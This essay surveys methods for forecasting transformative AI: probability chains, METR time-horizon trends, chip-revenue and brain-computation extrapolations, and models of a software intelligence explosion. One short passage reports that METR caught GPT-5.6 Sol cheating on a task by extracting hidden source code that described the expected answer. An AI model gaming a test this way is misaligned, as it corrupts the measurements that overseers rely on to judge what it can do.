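A low probability can also come from a long list of ordinary requirements. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who directs AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, made this argument in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, set a high bar. AI must be able to do nearly all valuable work for $25 an hour or less, and people must have deployed it at scale by 2043. A system more intelligent than any human wouldn't count if it cost too much to run. They listed ten steps and estimated the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

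| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
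| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Seven of the ten steps have a chance of at least 60% each, but together their chance is less than 14%. The other three steps reduce the total to 0.4%. Ten equally likely steps would give the same total at 58% each, and would need to be 79% each for the total to reach 10%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that this kind of calculation is "almost fated to produce low odds".

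The 16% for running costs lowers the overall estimate the most. It is based on an estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second. Computer hardware in 2023 was, in their view, about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain, and they expected it to improve at most about 100-fold within fifteen years. AI would therefore have to use far less computation than a brain does, which they thought possible but unlikely.

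Multiplying the chances of each step is valid only if each chance assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and this is easy to get wrong when the steps have a common cause. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI is an easy problem and each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, and a 50% chance that it is a hard problem and each step has a 26% chance. Viewed separately, every step has a 58% chance, and multiplying these gives 0.4%. But the real chance that all ten succeed is about 17%, almost all of it from the possibility that the problem is easy. Each success makes it more likely that the problem is easy, so a careful forecaster would raise her estimate from 58% for the first step to 76% for the second and 85% for the third.

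Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They say that they used conditional probabilities throughout, and that some of these are much higher than the unconditional ones. For example, they expect a world on its way to transformative AGI to build chip factories and power stations far faster than people do now. They also make the fair point that success can make later steps harder. A country that sees a rival build AGI might start a war, and governments might regulate more heavily once people fear for their jobs.

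Even so, one discovery could change several of the estimates at once. An algorithm as efficient as the brain's might learn quickly, run cheaply, control robots well and need far fewer chips. Raising the chance of the cost step to 80% would increase the total from 0.4% to only 2%, but if the steps for learning, robots and production also became certain, the total would reach 18%. The low total therefore depends on how likely the forecaster thinks such a discovery is.

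The calculation also assumes that every step is necessary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders compare technological progress to crossing a foggy forest where boulders block many of the paths. A forecaster can't rule out a crossing, they warn, until she has ruled out every path, including those she hasn't imagined. They tried to choose steps general enough to cover every path. But AI that automated scientific research could transform the world before it became cheaper than a cleaner, and it could rely on people for physical work where robots were lacking. If such AI counts as transformative, at least two of the ten steps are unnecessary.

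Some of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's evidence has also aged. To show how much was missing in 2023, they pointed out that programmers still couldn't simulate a worm with 302 neurons, and that carmakers had repeatedly promised self-driving cars too early. They thought it wasn't obvious that AI would drive as well and as cheaply as a person by 2043. By 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo was selling hundreds of thousands of driverless rides a week, though that doesn't show that it can match a human driver's cost. Using the same method, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100.

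### If one idea is missing, a small team could find it

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, also doubts that language models will lead to the most powerful AI, but he thinks intelligence has a fairly simple core, a learning algorithm that the human brain already uses and that somebody could discover. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) recalls a scenario that was common in AI safety a decade or two ago, in which a small team with very little computing power builds a system that goes from unimpressive to far beyond human ability within days, weeks or perhaps months. Most researchers in the field now consider this extremely unlikely or already refuted, but Byrnes thinks it is much closer to the truth than they do.

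Byrnes argues that because language models imitate human writing, even an early and rather poor one can produce something useful, so the public sees the technology improve in stages. A brain-like algorithm would have to work things out for itself and might do nothing of interest until it was nearly complete. He expects that it would then take little further work to turn a system that mattered at all into a superintelligence.

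Estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ enormously. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough. One Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use in large numbers, can do about that many. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that it would take between 100,000 and a million such chips. If Carlsmith is right, a small team could afford to run a brain-like system, although finding the algorithm and training it would take more computing power.

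One commenter on the post objected that a simple idea can still take a long time to get right. A thirty-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet researchers needed many years to build today's systems. The commenter also thought developers would probably combine a brain-like algorithm with imitation or with existing language models, which would make progress more gradual and give outsiders more chance to notice it.

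Readers of the post also debated how soon anyone will find the algorithm. One saw no compelling reason to expect a breakthrough within five or ten years, because neuroscience is an old field and still hasn't discovered how the brain produces intelligence. Another replied that computing power has only recently become cheap enough for the necessary training runs. If cost was the main obstacle, earlier failures are much weaker evidence against a breakthrough in the next ten years. But the reply also assumes that researchers know roughly what to try once they have the computers.

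Learning on the job, the ability Patel thinks AI is missing, could also have sudden effects. He expects that once AI has it, copies working throughout the economy will be able to pool what each has learned. The result could look like an intelligence explosion even if AI never sped up AI research.

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson started from a similar gap in knowledge and reached the opposite conclusion. He wrote in *The Singularity Is Far* (2008) that people would have to answer vastly easier questions before they could build human-level AI, and that nobody knew how to answer those either. If forced to guess, he would have said the work would take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that Aaronson was treating his own ignorance of the solution as knowledge that it was far away. A problem feels hard to anyone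 who doesn't know how to solve it, whether the solution is five years off or a hundred.

The history of flight supports Yudkowsky. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* recounts that in 1903 the New York Times suggested a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years, about two months before the Wright brothers flew. The physicist Leo Szilard was the first to predict nuclear chain reactions correctly, but even he couldn't have told the American government in 1939 that a bomb would be ready to test in six years. These are famous successes, though, and many other ideas that looked equally distant did take a long time or still haven't been achieved.

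A forecaster who believes that one idea is missing can treat its discovery like radioactive decay, with the same chance every year but an unknown half-life. Suppose she gives equal odds to a half-life of five years, because many capable people are now searching with cheap computers, and to one of fifty years, because the problem may be as hard as Aaronson thought. Her median for the discovery is then 13 years away, with an 80% interval of 1.4 to 116 years. If the idea also needs five years of engineering, as Byrnes's critics might expect, the interval for transformative AI becomes 6.4 to 121 years. The delay barely changes the upper end, but it rules out arrival within five years.

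## Extrapolating trends in ability, computing power and money

Other forecasters choose something measurable, decide what level it would have to reach for AI to be transformative, and extend the past trend to that level. If the trend continues, the length of software task that AI can complete would reach a full working year in about two years. If the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, kept doubling annually, it would equal the world's pay for remote work in a little over five years. But Erdil (2025) points out in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that extending the trend in workers' share of American income gives a date a century or more away.

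### How METR measures ability

The first of these trends comes from METR, whose paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon to measure it. An AI system's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, and for some tasks it has to rely on an expert's estimate. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR does this for more than a hundred tasks and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

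p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the system completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need, and AI systems usually finish several times faster. The system's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for somebody new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An employee who knew the code might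 need much less time.

The 2025 paper reported that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, and later estimates by other groups were about four months.

A working year is about 2,000 hours. From the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview, that is a factor of 125, or almost exactly seven doublings. Counting from May 2026, the wait depends on which doubling time continues:

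| Doubling time | Wait | Horizon of one working year |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 1.7 years | early 2028 |
| 4 months | 2.3 years | autumn 2028 |
| 7 months | 4.1 years | mid-2030 |

METR warned that it had too few long tasks to reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the example starts at the limit of what METR could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements with a new set that includes much longer tasks. According to The Information, as reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent systems such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week, and the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow fiftyfold, from 40 hours to 2,000, in 20 months. It would reach 2,000 hours in the summer of 2028, close to the dates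 in the first two rows of the table.

### Errors in the line

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler reworked METR's analysis to allow for mistakes in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error that size would shift the date of a one-year horizon by only 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the latest rate. It would be a more serious problem if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, because that could distort the doubling time. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

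The statistician William Fithian found a different problem when he re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI systems crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so it may explain part of the apparent acceleration in those years. It can't explain the later growth from about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 to about 40 hours for Astra, released in September 2026. That is four and a half doublings in less than seventeen months, although METR changed its tasks in between.

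AI systems also cheat. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR scored such attempts.

Horizons are also much shorter at higher success rates. At 80%, the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, a quarter of its 50% horizon. If METR's curve through those two figures kept its shape at higher success rates, the 90% horizon would be 1 hour 47 minutes and the 99% horizon about ten minutes. METR doesn't measure a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks, but it expects the trend to be similar. If so, the 99% horizon would grow at the same pace as the 50% horizon but reach any given length 6.6 doublings later, or a little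 over two years at four months each.

The shape of the curve can matter more than any of these measurements. A timeline model that accompanied *AI 2027* gave 40 to 45% of its weight to a trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, even an infinite number of doublings takes only

T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 10T

When T is four months, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its starting value. A system with a 16-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours in 21 months, and a system with a one-second horizon would take 36 months. With a constant four-month doubling time, the second system would need seven and a half years.

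Critics identified this weakness in 2025. One of them tried starting horizons from 15 milliseconds to four hours, and the dates from that part of the model hardly changed. One of the model's forecasters agreed that its behaviour at very short horizons looked wrong. He said they had chosen the numbers with the AI systems of the time in mind, and he still thought the basic idea was reasonable. Somebody who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one, so later doublings may well be easier. But that was a judgement about skills, and the data available then could be explained without it. In the 2025 paper, a steady exponential fitted better than a straight line or a curve that becomes infinite at a fixed date.

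### The same trend inside AI companies

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check the answers. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons varied widely. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several powers of ten.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, compared the trend with records of how AI performs inside the companies that make it. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for tasks that were unclear or impossible. Extrapolating from benchmark scores gives horizons 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. If the gap stayed at 33 times, it would delay the forecast by only five doublings,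 or 20 months. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

The company's own account sounds very different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, in its November 2026 edition, reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to those four percentages, and treating each group of tasks as if it had a single typical length, gives these rough estimates:

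| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Further wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 4 years |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 20 years |

The same records therefore support both a fast trend and a slow one. OpenAI's agents became much better at long tasks, but because success rates now fall less steeply with length, the curve implies little improvement in their reliability on short ones. These estimates are rough, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data. Still, the October result is close to Naam's, which suggests that he and the optimists disagree partly because they look at different success rates.

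Other tests of real work also give lower results than METR's main trend. Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* METR's November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

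A one-year horizon in 2028 is therefore a reasonable forecast for well-defined software tasks that a computer can check. It is much weaker evidence of when AI could run a research project, which requires first deciding what is worth doing. The METR trend would have to hold for that kind of work too before it could give a date for transformative AI, and so far it has only partly done so.

### Following the money

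Erdil doubts that any test score can show how close AI is to doing most remote work. He prefers revenue, because customers pay for what AI can do for them in practice. His threshold is the total pay for work that people could do remotely:

1. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP.
2. Jobs that people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year.
3. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives roughly $30 trillion.
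4. Fewer jobs elsewhere can be done remotely, so he reduces the total to $20 trillion.

For the trend he used Nvidia's revenue, which the company publishes every quarter and which includes chip sales to both AI laboratories and large technology companies. In April 2025 he found that it would reach $20 trillion in seven to eight years if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. But since early 2023 the growth had been closer to a straight line, with annualised revenue rising by about $20 billion each quarter. At that pace, it would take about 250 years to reach $20 trillion.

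Erdil considered the straight line far too pessimistic, but he didn't expect the percentage growth rate to last either. The revenue of internet companies doubled every year during the 1990s, then grew about ten times more slowly after the dotcom boom. He thought a curve between the two extremes was most plausible, with the growth rate falling by about 30% each time revenue doubles, compared with 50% on a straight line. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

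Nvidia's results since then make it possible to compare the three curves. Revenue for the quarter to 25 October 2026 was $115.8 billion, up 103% on a year earlier, as NVIDIA announced in November. That is $463 billion a year. The table below starts each curve from about $160 billion a year, Nvidia's approximate rate at the beginning of 2025, and uses Erdil's seven to eight years to set the initial growth rate for the two curved ones. The last column restarts each curve from the latest quarter, using the growth of the past year:

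| Curve | Annualised revenue it predicted for October 2026 | New date for $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | $300 billion | about 2110 |
| Growth slows by 30% per doubling | $390 billion | about 2043 |
| Constant percentage growth | $490 billion | early 2032 |

Actual revenue has followed the constant-growth curve most closely, ending about 5% below it. The straight line was far too low, as annualised revenue rose by an average of $59 billion a quarter in the past year, about three times the increase that Erdil had observed.

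The intermediate curve could still turn out to be right, since less than two years have passed and it mainly concerns much higher revenues. The fast curve has a limit, because revenue can't double many more times before there is no other spending left to replace, unless the economy starts to grow much faster. Erdil's figures imply a world economy of a little over $100 trillion, so $20 trillion is nearly a fifth of it, while Nvidia's sales are now about 0.4%.

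A more basic problem is that Nvidia's sales measure what companies are willing to bet on AI. The buyers may expect to earn the money back years later, or may never earn it back. But AI companies' revenue has also grown faster than Erdil expected. His 2023 prediction, which he discussed in his conversation with Barnett, was that a leading laboratory might earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year a decade later. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI was already well inside that range.

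This affects how much weight Erdil's median deserves. In November 2023 he thought AI would be able to do any remote job in about 40 years. He later told Barnett 30 years, and his 2025 essay gives 20. Barnett asked why, if every revision went in the same direction, he didn't "update all the way" to an earlier date. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias. He also doesn't accept that progress in mathematics and programming is strong evidence about the rest of the economy, which depends more on agency, common sense and the ability to adapt plans. The revenue figures give him a good reason to revise his forecast again, because he had called them the most informative evidence.

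### Comparing computers with brains

Forecasters can also base their threshold on biology. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation training a transformative AI system would take and when someone could afford it.

Her lowest anchor was the computation a human brain performs during childhood and early adulthood. At 10¹⁵ operations a second for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, this comes to 10²⁴ operations. Her highest was the computation performed by every nervous system in the history of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. She gave most weight to estimates between these two, based on how much more training a neural network needs as it gets larger. She then forecast the price of computation, improvements in algorithms and the amount an investor would spend, and arrived at a median date of around 2050.

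If the computation that a developer could afford, counting gains from better algorithms, grew tenfold every two years, it would take 34 years to go from the lowest anchor to the highest. Developers have already passed the lowest one. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the figure for a human life, but GPT-4 did not transform civilisation. Cotra had given that anchor little weight.

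She has since moved her dates earlier several times. In 2022 she changed her median to 2040, partly because she had decided that automating AI research would be enough to transform the world, and partly because she thought that training methods needing less computing power might suffice. By late 2023 her median date for the automation of remote jobs was about 2036. She now works at METR, which estimated in November 2026 that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI itself. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted her that month as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

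The ten-year shift in Cotra's forecast between 2020 and 2022 came mostly from changes in her views about what AI would have to do and how developers could train it, not from any discovery about the brain. The biological anchors set the scale of the calculation, but other judgements largely determined the date.

Erdil's version considers the computation needed to run AI instead of the computation needed to train it. He asks when all the world's AI chips together will do more work than all human brains. If the price of computation keeps falling at its recent rate, one dollar will buy about 3 × 10²⁰ operations in 20 years' time. He assumes that the world will then spend $10 trillion a year on computing in data centres. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this buys

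(3 × 10²⁰ × 10¹³) / (3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²⁶ operations a second

Eight billion brains, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations a second in total. The chips would therefore perform about ten times as many, and Erdil treats this as a reasonable default for when AI's work becomes more important to the economy than people's.

At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform about 4 × 10²¹ operations a second, one two-thousandth of the total for all human brains. The chips' total would have to double eleven times to match that of the brains. Erdil's assumptions imply a doubling about every 16 months, so the chips would match the brains around 2040. If the chips' total doubled every year, they would do so by the end of 2035.

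One objection is that computers are usually far more efficient than people once they can do a task at all. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on the tasks that remain. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that some of the things people do most easily are very hard for computers. Evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to make brains good at seeing, moving and coping with surprises, but almost none to make them good at arithmetic. Computers are therefore billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but only about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at the sort of online research AI agents do.

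He also estimated in 2025 that the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each H100-equivalent of computing power, roughly the world's economic output per person. That figure had barely changed since ChatGPT's release, even though AI had become much more capable. Revenue is a crude way to compare AI with human workers, because AI companies may charge much less than their products are worth to customers. But the estimate gives some support to his view that early AI workers won't be hundreds of times more productive than people for the same amount of computation.

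The estimate of the brain's computing power matters much more. If the brain needs ten times as many operations a second as Erdil assumes, parity comes about four and a half years later at his pace. With the 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed, the delay is 23 to 27 years. A system could also transform science without matching humanity's combined brainpower, since only a small fraction of people do research.

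### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus, who shared the 2018 Nobel prize in economics, bases his much later date on national statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he examined the idea that improvements in computing will eventually make economic growth accelerate sharply and keep accelerating. He argued that if this is about to happen, there should already be signs of it in the economy.

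The crucial question is how easily computers and other capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, owners of capital receive a growing share of income as capital becomes more plentiful. If it is below 1, scarce human labour holds everything else back and takes a growing share instead. In a standard model with these two inputs, where s is capital's share of income,

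growth rate of s/(1 − s) = (1 − 1/σ) × (growth of capital − growth of labour)

Suppose that σ is 1.5 and that capital, which now receives 40% of income, grows three percentage points a year faster than labour. Capital's share would then take about 260 years to reach 90%. If capital grew thirty points faster, it would take about 26 years. The forecast therefore depends on whether AI makes investment grow many times faster than usual.

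Nordhaus tested for several signs of this process, including faster productivity growth, a rising capital share and a shift of investment towards computers and software. Most of these signs were absent. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were both rising, but so slowly that the singularity would still be a century or more away.

His data predate ChatGPT, and investment has changed a great deal since then. Nvidia's data-centre revenue alone was $107.6 billion in the latest quarter, up 110% in a year. Extending the old trend in his measure of information capital is therefore a poor guide to the future. But faster investment would bring the singularity closer only if AI could replace labour and raise output, and the evidence on output is weaker. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but the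 number of software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Checking, coordination and customers' limited time could explain the difference.

McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

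Firms are also adopting AI at an ordinary speed. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026) reported Census figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate, six percentage points a year, the share would reach 90% in late 2037, and many of those firms would use AI for only part of their work.

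The new data therefore weaken Nordhaus's estimate of a century but don't establish a near date. Investment has boomed, but there is no clear sign yet of the faster growth in output that his singularity requires. His tests would also give little warning if AI first transformed research inside a few companies, because national statistics record an invention's effects only after people start to use it.

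## Whether AI research can speed itself up

If AI transforms research inside a few companies first, it will probably start with AI research, which would affect when every later advance arrives. Suppose two forecasters agree that an AI system will be able to do an AI researcher's whole job by 2030, and that at today's pace it would take another twenty years to build one that can do all remote work. If one expects the pace to stay the same and the other expects automated researchers to make progress ten times faster, the first will predict 2050 for the later system and the second will predict 2032.

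Erdil considers this kind of speed-up essential to the popular arguments that transformative AI will arrive in much less than ten years. The quickest version is a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI algorithms faster and faster without matching growth in computing hardware. It would not have to wait for new chip factories or power stations.

I. J. Good thought that his ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) argues instead that even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down if improvements became harder to find or something else the research needed ran short.

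### The feedback model

The usual model is a more general version of the research equation behind Davidson's base rates:

dA/dt = R^a × A^(1−b)

Here A is the level of AI software, measured by how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can do, and R is research effort. The exponent a describes how much progress increases with effort. If a is 1, doubling the effort doubles the progress. If researchers duplicate each other's work, a is lower. The exponent b describes how quickly improvements become harder to find as software gets better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, R^a / A^b, which falls as A rises unless research effort keeps growing.

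While people do the research, R depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips do more research, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(a−b). If a/b is above 1, growth gets faster as software improves. If a/b is below 1, growth slows, and if it is exactly 1, software keeps improving at a constant percentage rate.

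*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates this with an automated researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. In one case, each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the one before (a ratio of 0.63), and in the other it takes one and a half times as many (a ratio of 1.71).

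| Doubling | Papers needed, ratio 0.63 | Months | Papers needed, ratio 1.71 | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but ten doublings take almost nineteen years in the first and seven and a half months in the second. The model predicts infinite progress after eight months in the second case, but in practice the ratio would have to fall as software approached the physical limits of the hardware. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect those limits to be just above human ability, since humans are merely the first species clever enough to do science.

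Progress can also be very fast for a while when the ratio is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and the ratio is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in ten months. Eth and Davidson guess that a thirtyfold gain is similar to the current yearly gain from software, hardware and spending combined. With a ratio of 3, the doublings after the first take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the infinite series, including the first doubling, adds up to less than twelve weeks.

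The length of that first doubling depends on how many automated researchers a company can run at the start. Training a leading AI system takes so much computing power that in 2025 the same chips could probably have run hundreds of thousands of copies of it afterwards. Eth and Davidson expected the number of copies to reach many millions within a few years, and guessed that the doubling time for software might drop from about six months to one or two. They added that it might not drop if the first automated researchers needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, because ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people.

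### What the ratio might be

Past research gives a rough estimate of a/b, because when progress is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. For algorithms of all kinds, Eth and Davidson compared a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gave a ratio of 4, though they warned readers to be especially skeptical of it.

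Epoch AI's central estimates for narrower fields, which Eth and Davidson also used, were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for the data efficiency of AI that learns by trial and error, and 3.5 for a type of logic problem. The image-recognition estimate had a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

Eth and Davidson thought these figures left out a lot. Better training methods combine with better ways of using a trained model, which might double the ratio, and entirely new abilities might double it again. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. They then lowered it to 0.5 to 2, because the historical gains came while researchers had increasing computing power. The threshold of 1 is well inside the final range, and the adjustments are about as large as the differences between the original estimates.

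In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) found the same problem with estimates for image recognition, language models and learning by trial and error. The ranges included values on both sides of 1, and the data on research effort and results were very imperfect. More elaborate forecasts must also use weak evidence. A LessWrong reader of Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) complained that half the inputs to one of its estimates were guesses by five laboratory employees.

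### Chips, messy jobs and algorithms that need scale

An automated researcher still has to test its ideas, and the tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other development work. If half of a project's time is spent thinking and half waiting for experiments, AI that made the thinking instantaneous would only cut the project's length in half. Erdil expects shortages of computing power and data to stop a software-only explosion in this way.

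Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn a lot from small experiments: OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from systems trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment started and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. They could also work on prompts and other software around a trained model, which takes less computation.

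The same argument applies to the months it takes to train a new system. If algorithms became thirty times more efficient, developers could cut the training run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to make the system more capable. If each run took a third as long as the last, a two-month run and all its successors would take three months in total. Eth and Davidson therefore expect training time to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. But these replies depend on the workarounds being good enough, and nobody has tested them with a fixed supply of chips. Whitfill and a co-author tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

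Erdil also thinks people underrate how much a researcher's job involves. Real workplaces are full of complications that have little to do with writing code or interpreting results, so he doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general. If he is right, the feedback loop would start too late to speed up the automation of remote work by much, however fast it ran afterwards.

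AI could still automate some parts of research early, especially those where a computer can check the answer. Cunningham and colleagues show why this might produce only a short spurt of progress. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that each use half the computing power. Even if AI reduced the computing power needed for one to nothing, the total would only halve, and further progress would depend on the other. AI might also become much better at optimising code and proving theorems without improving much at work whose results are harder to judge. But a narrow system might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, which could help with everything.

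The objection about scale concerns what "better software" means. Many important algorithms seem to help only when developers train very large systems. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which the capability of an AI system is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is the computing power used for training. If A and T are both 100, C is 10,000. Raising A to 1,000 changes nothing, because the new algorithms need more computing power than the developer has. A software-only explosion would then be impossible. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large systems because their computing power kept growing. If it stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of what they had.

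Erdil admits that his arguments are "not very strong", and thinks a software-only explosion would be about as likely as not if they failed. In April 2025 he gave about a 10% chance that, at some point in the next decade, algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in a row while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled. These figures imply a roughly 20% chance that his arguments are wrong. He thinks a broader explosion, in which AI speeds up the whole economy and the economy supplies more chips and data, is quite plausible. That could begin only after AI had automated much of the economy, so it wouldn't lead to remote work being automated much sooner.

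### Evidence from 2026

AI companies now use AI heavily in their own research, but most of the figures on this come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) argues that public tests can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. In one such test, a system must reproduce the results of published papers from their code and data. Scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. Reproducing a result is necessary for research, but it is much easier than finding a new one.

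Anthropic tracks how much of its AI research Claude "leads", meaning that Claude carries out the work under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (September 2026). Anthropic's own models made the ratings. In another internal comparison, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

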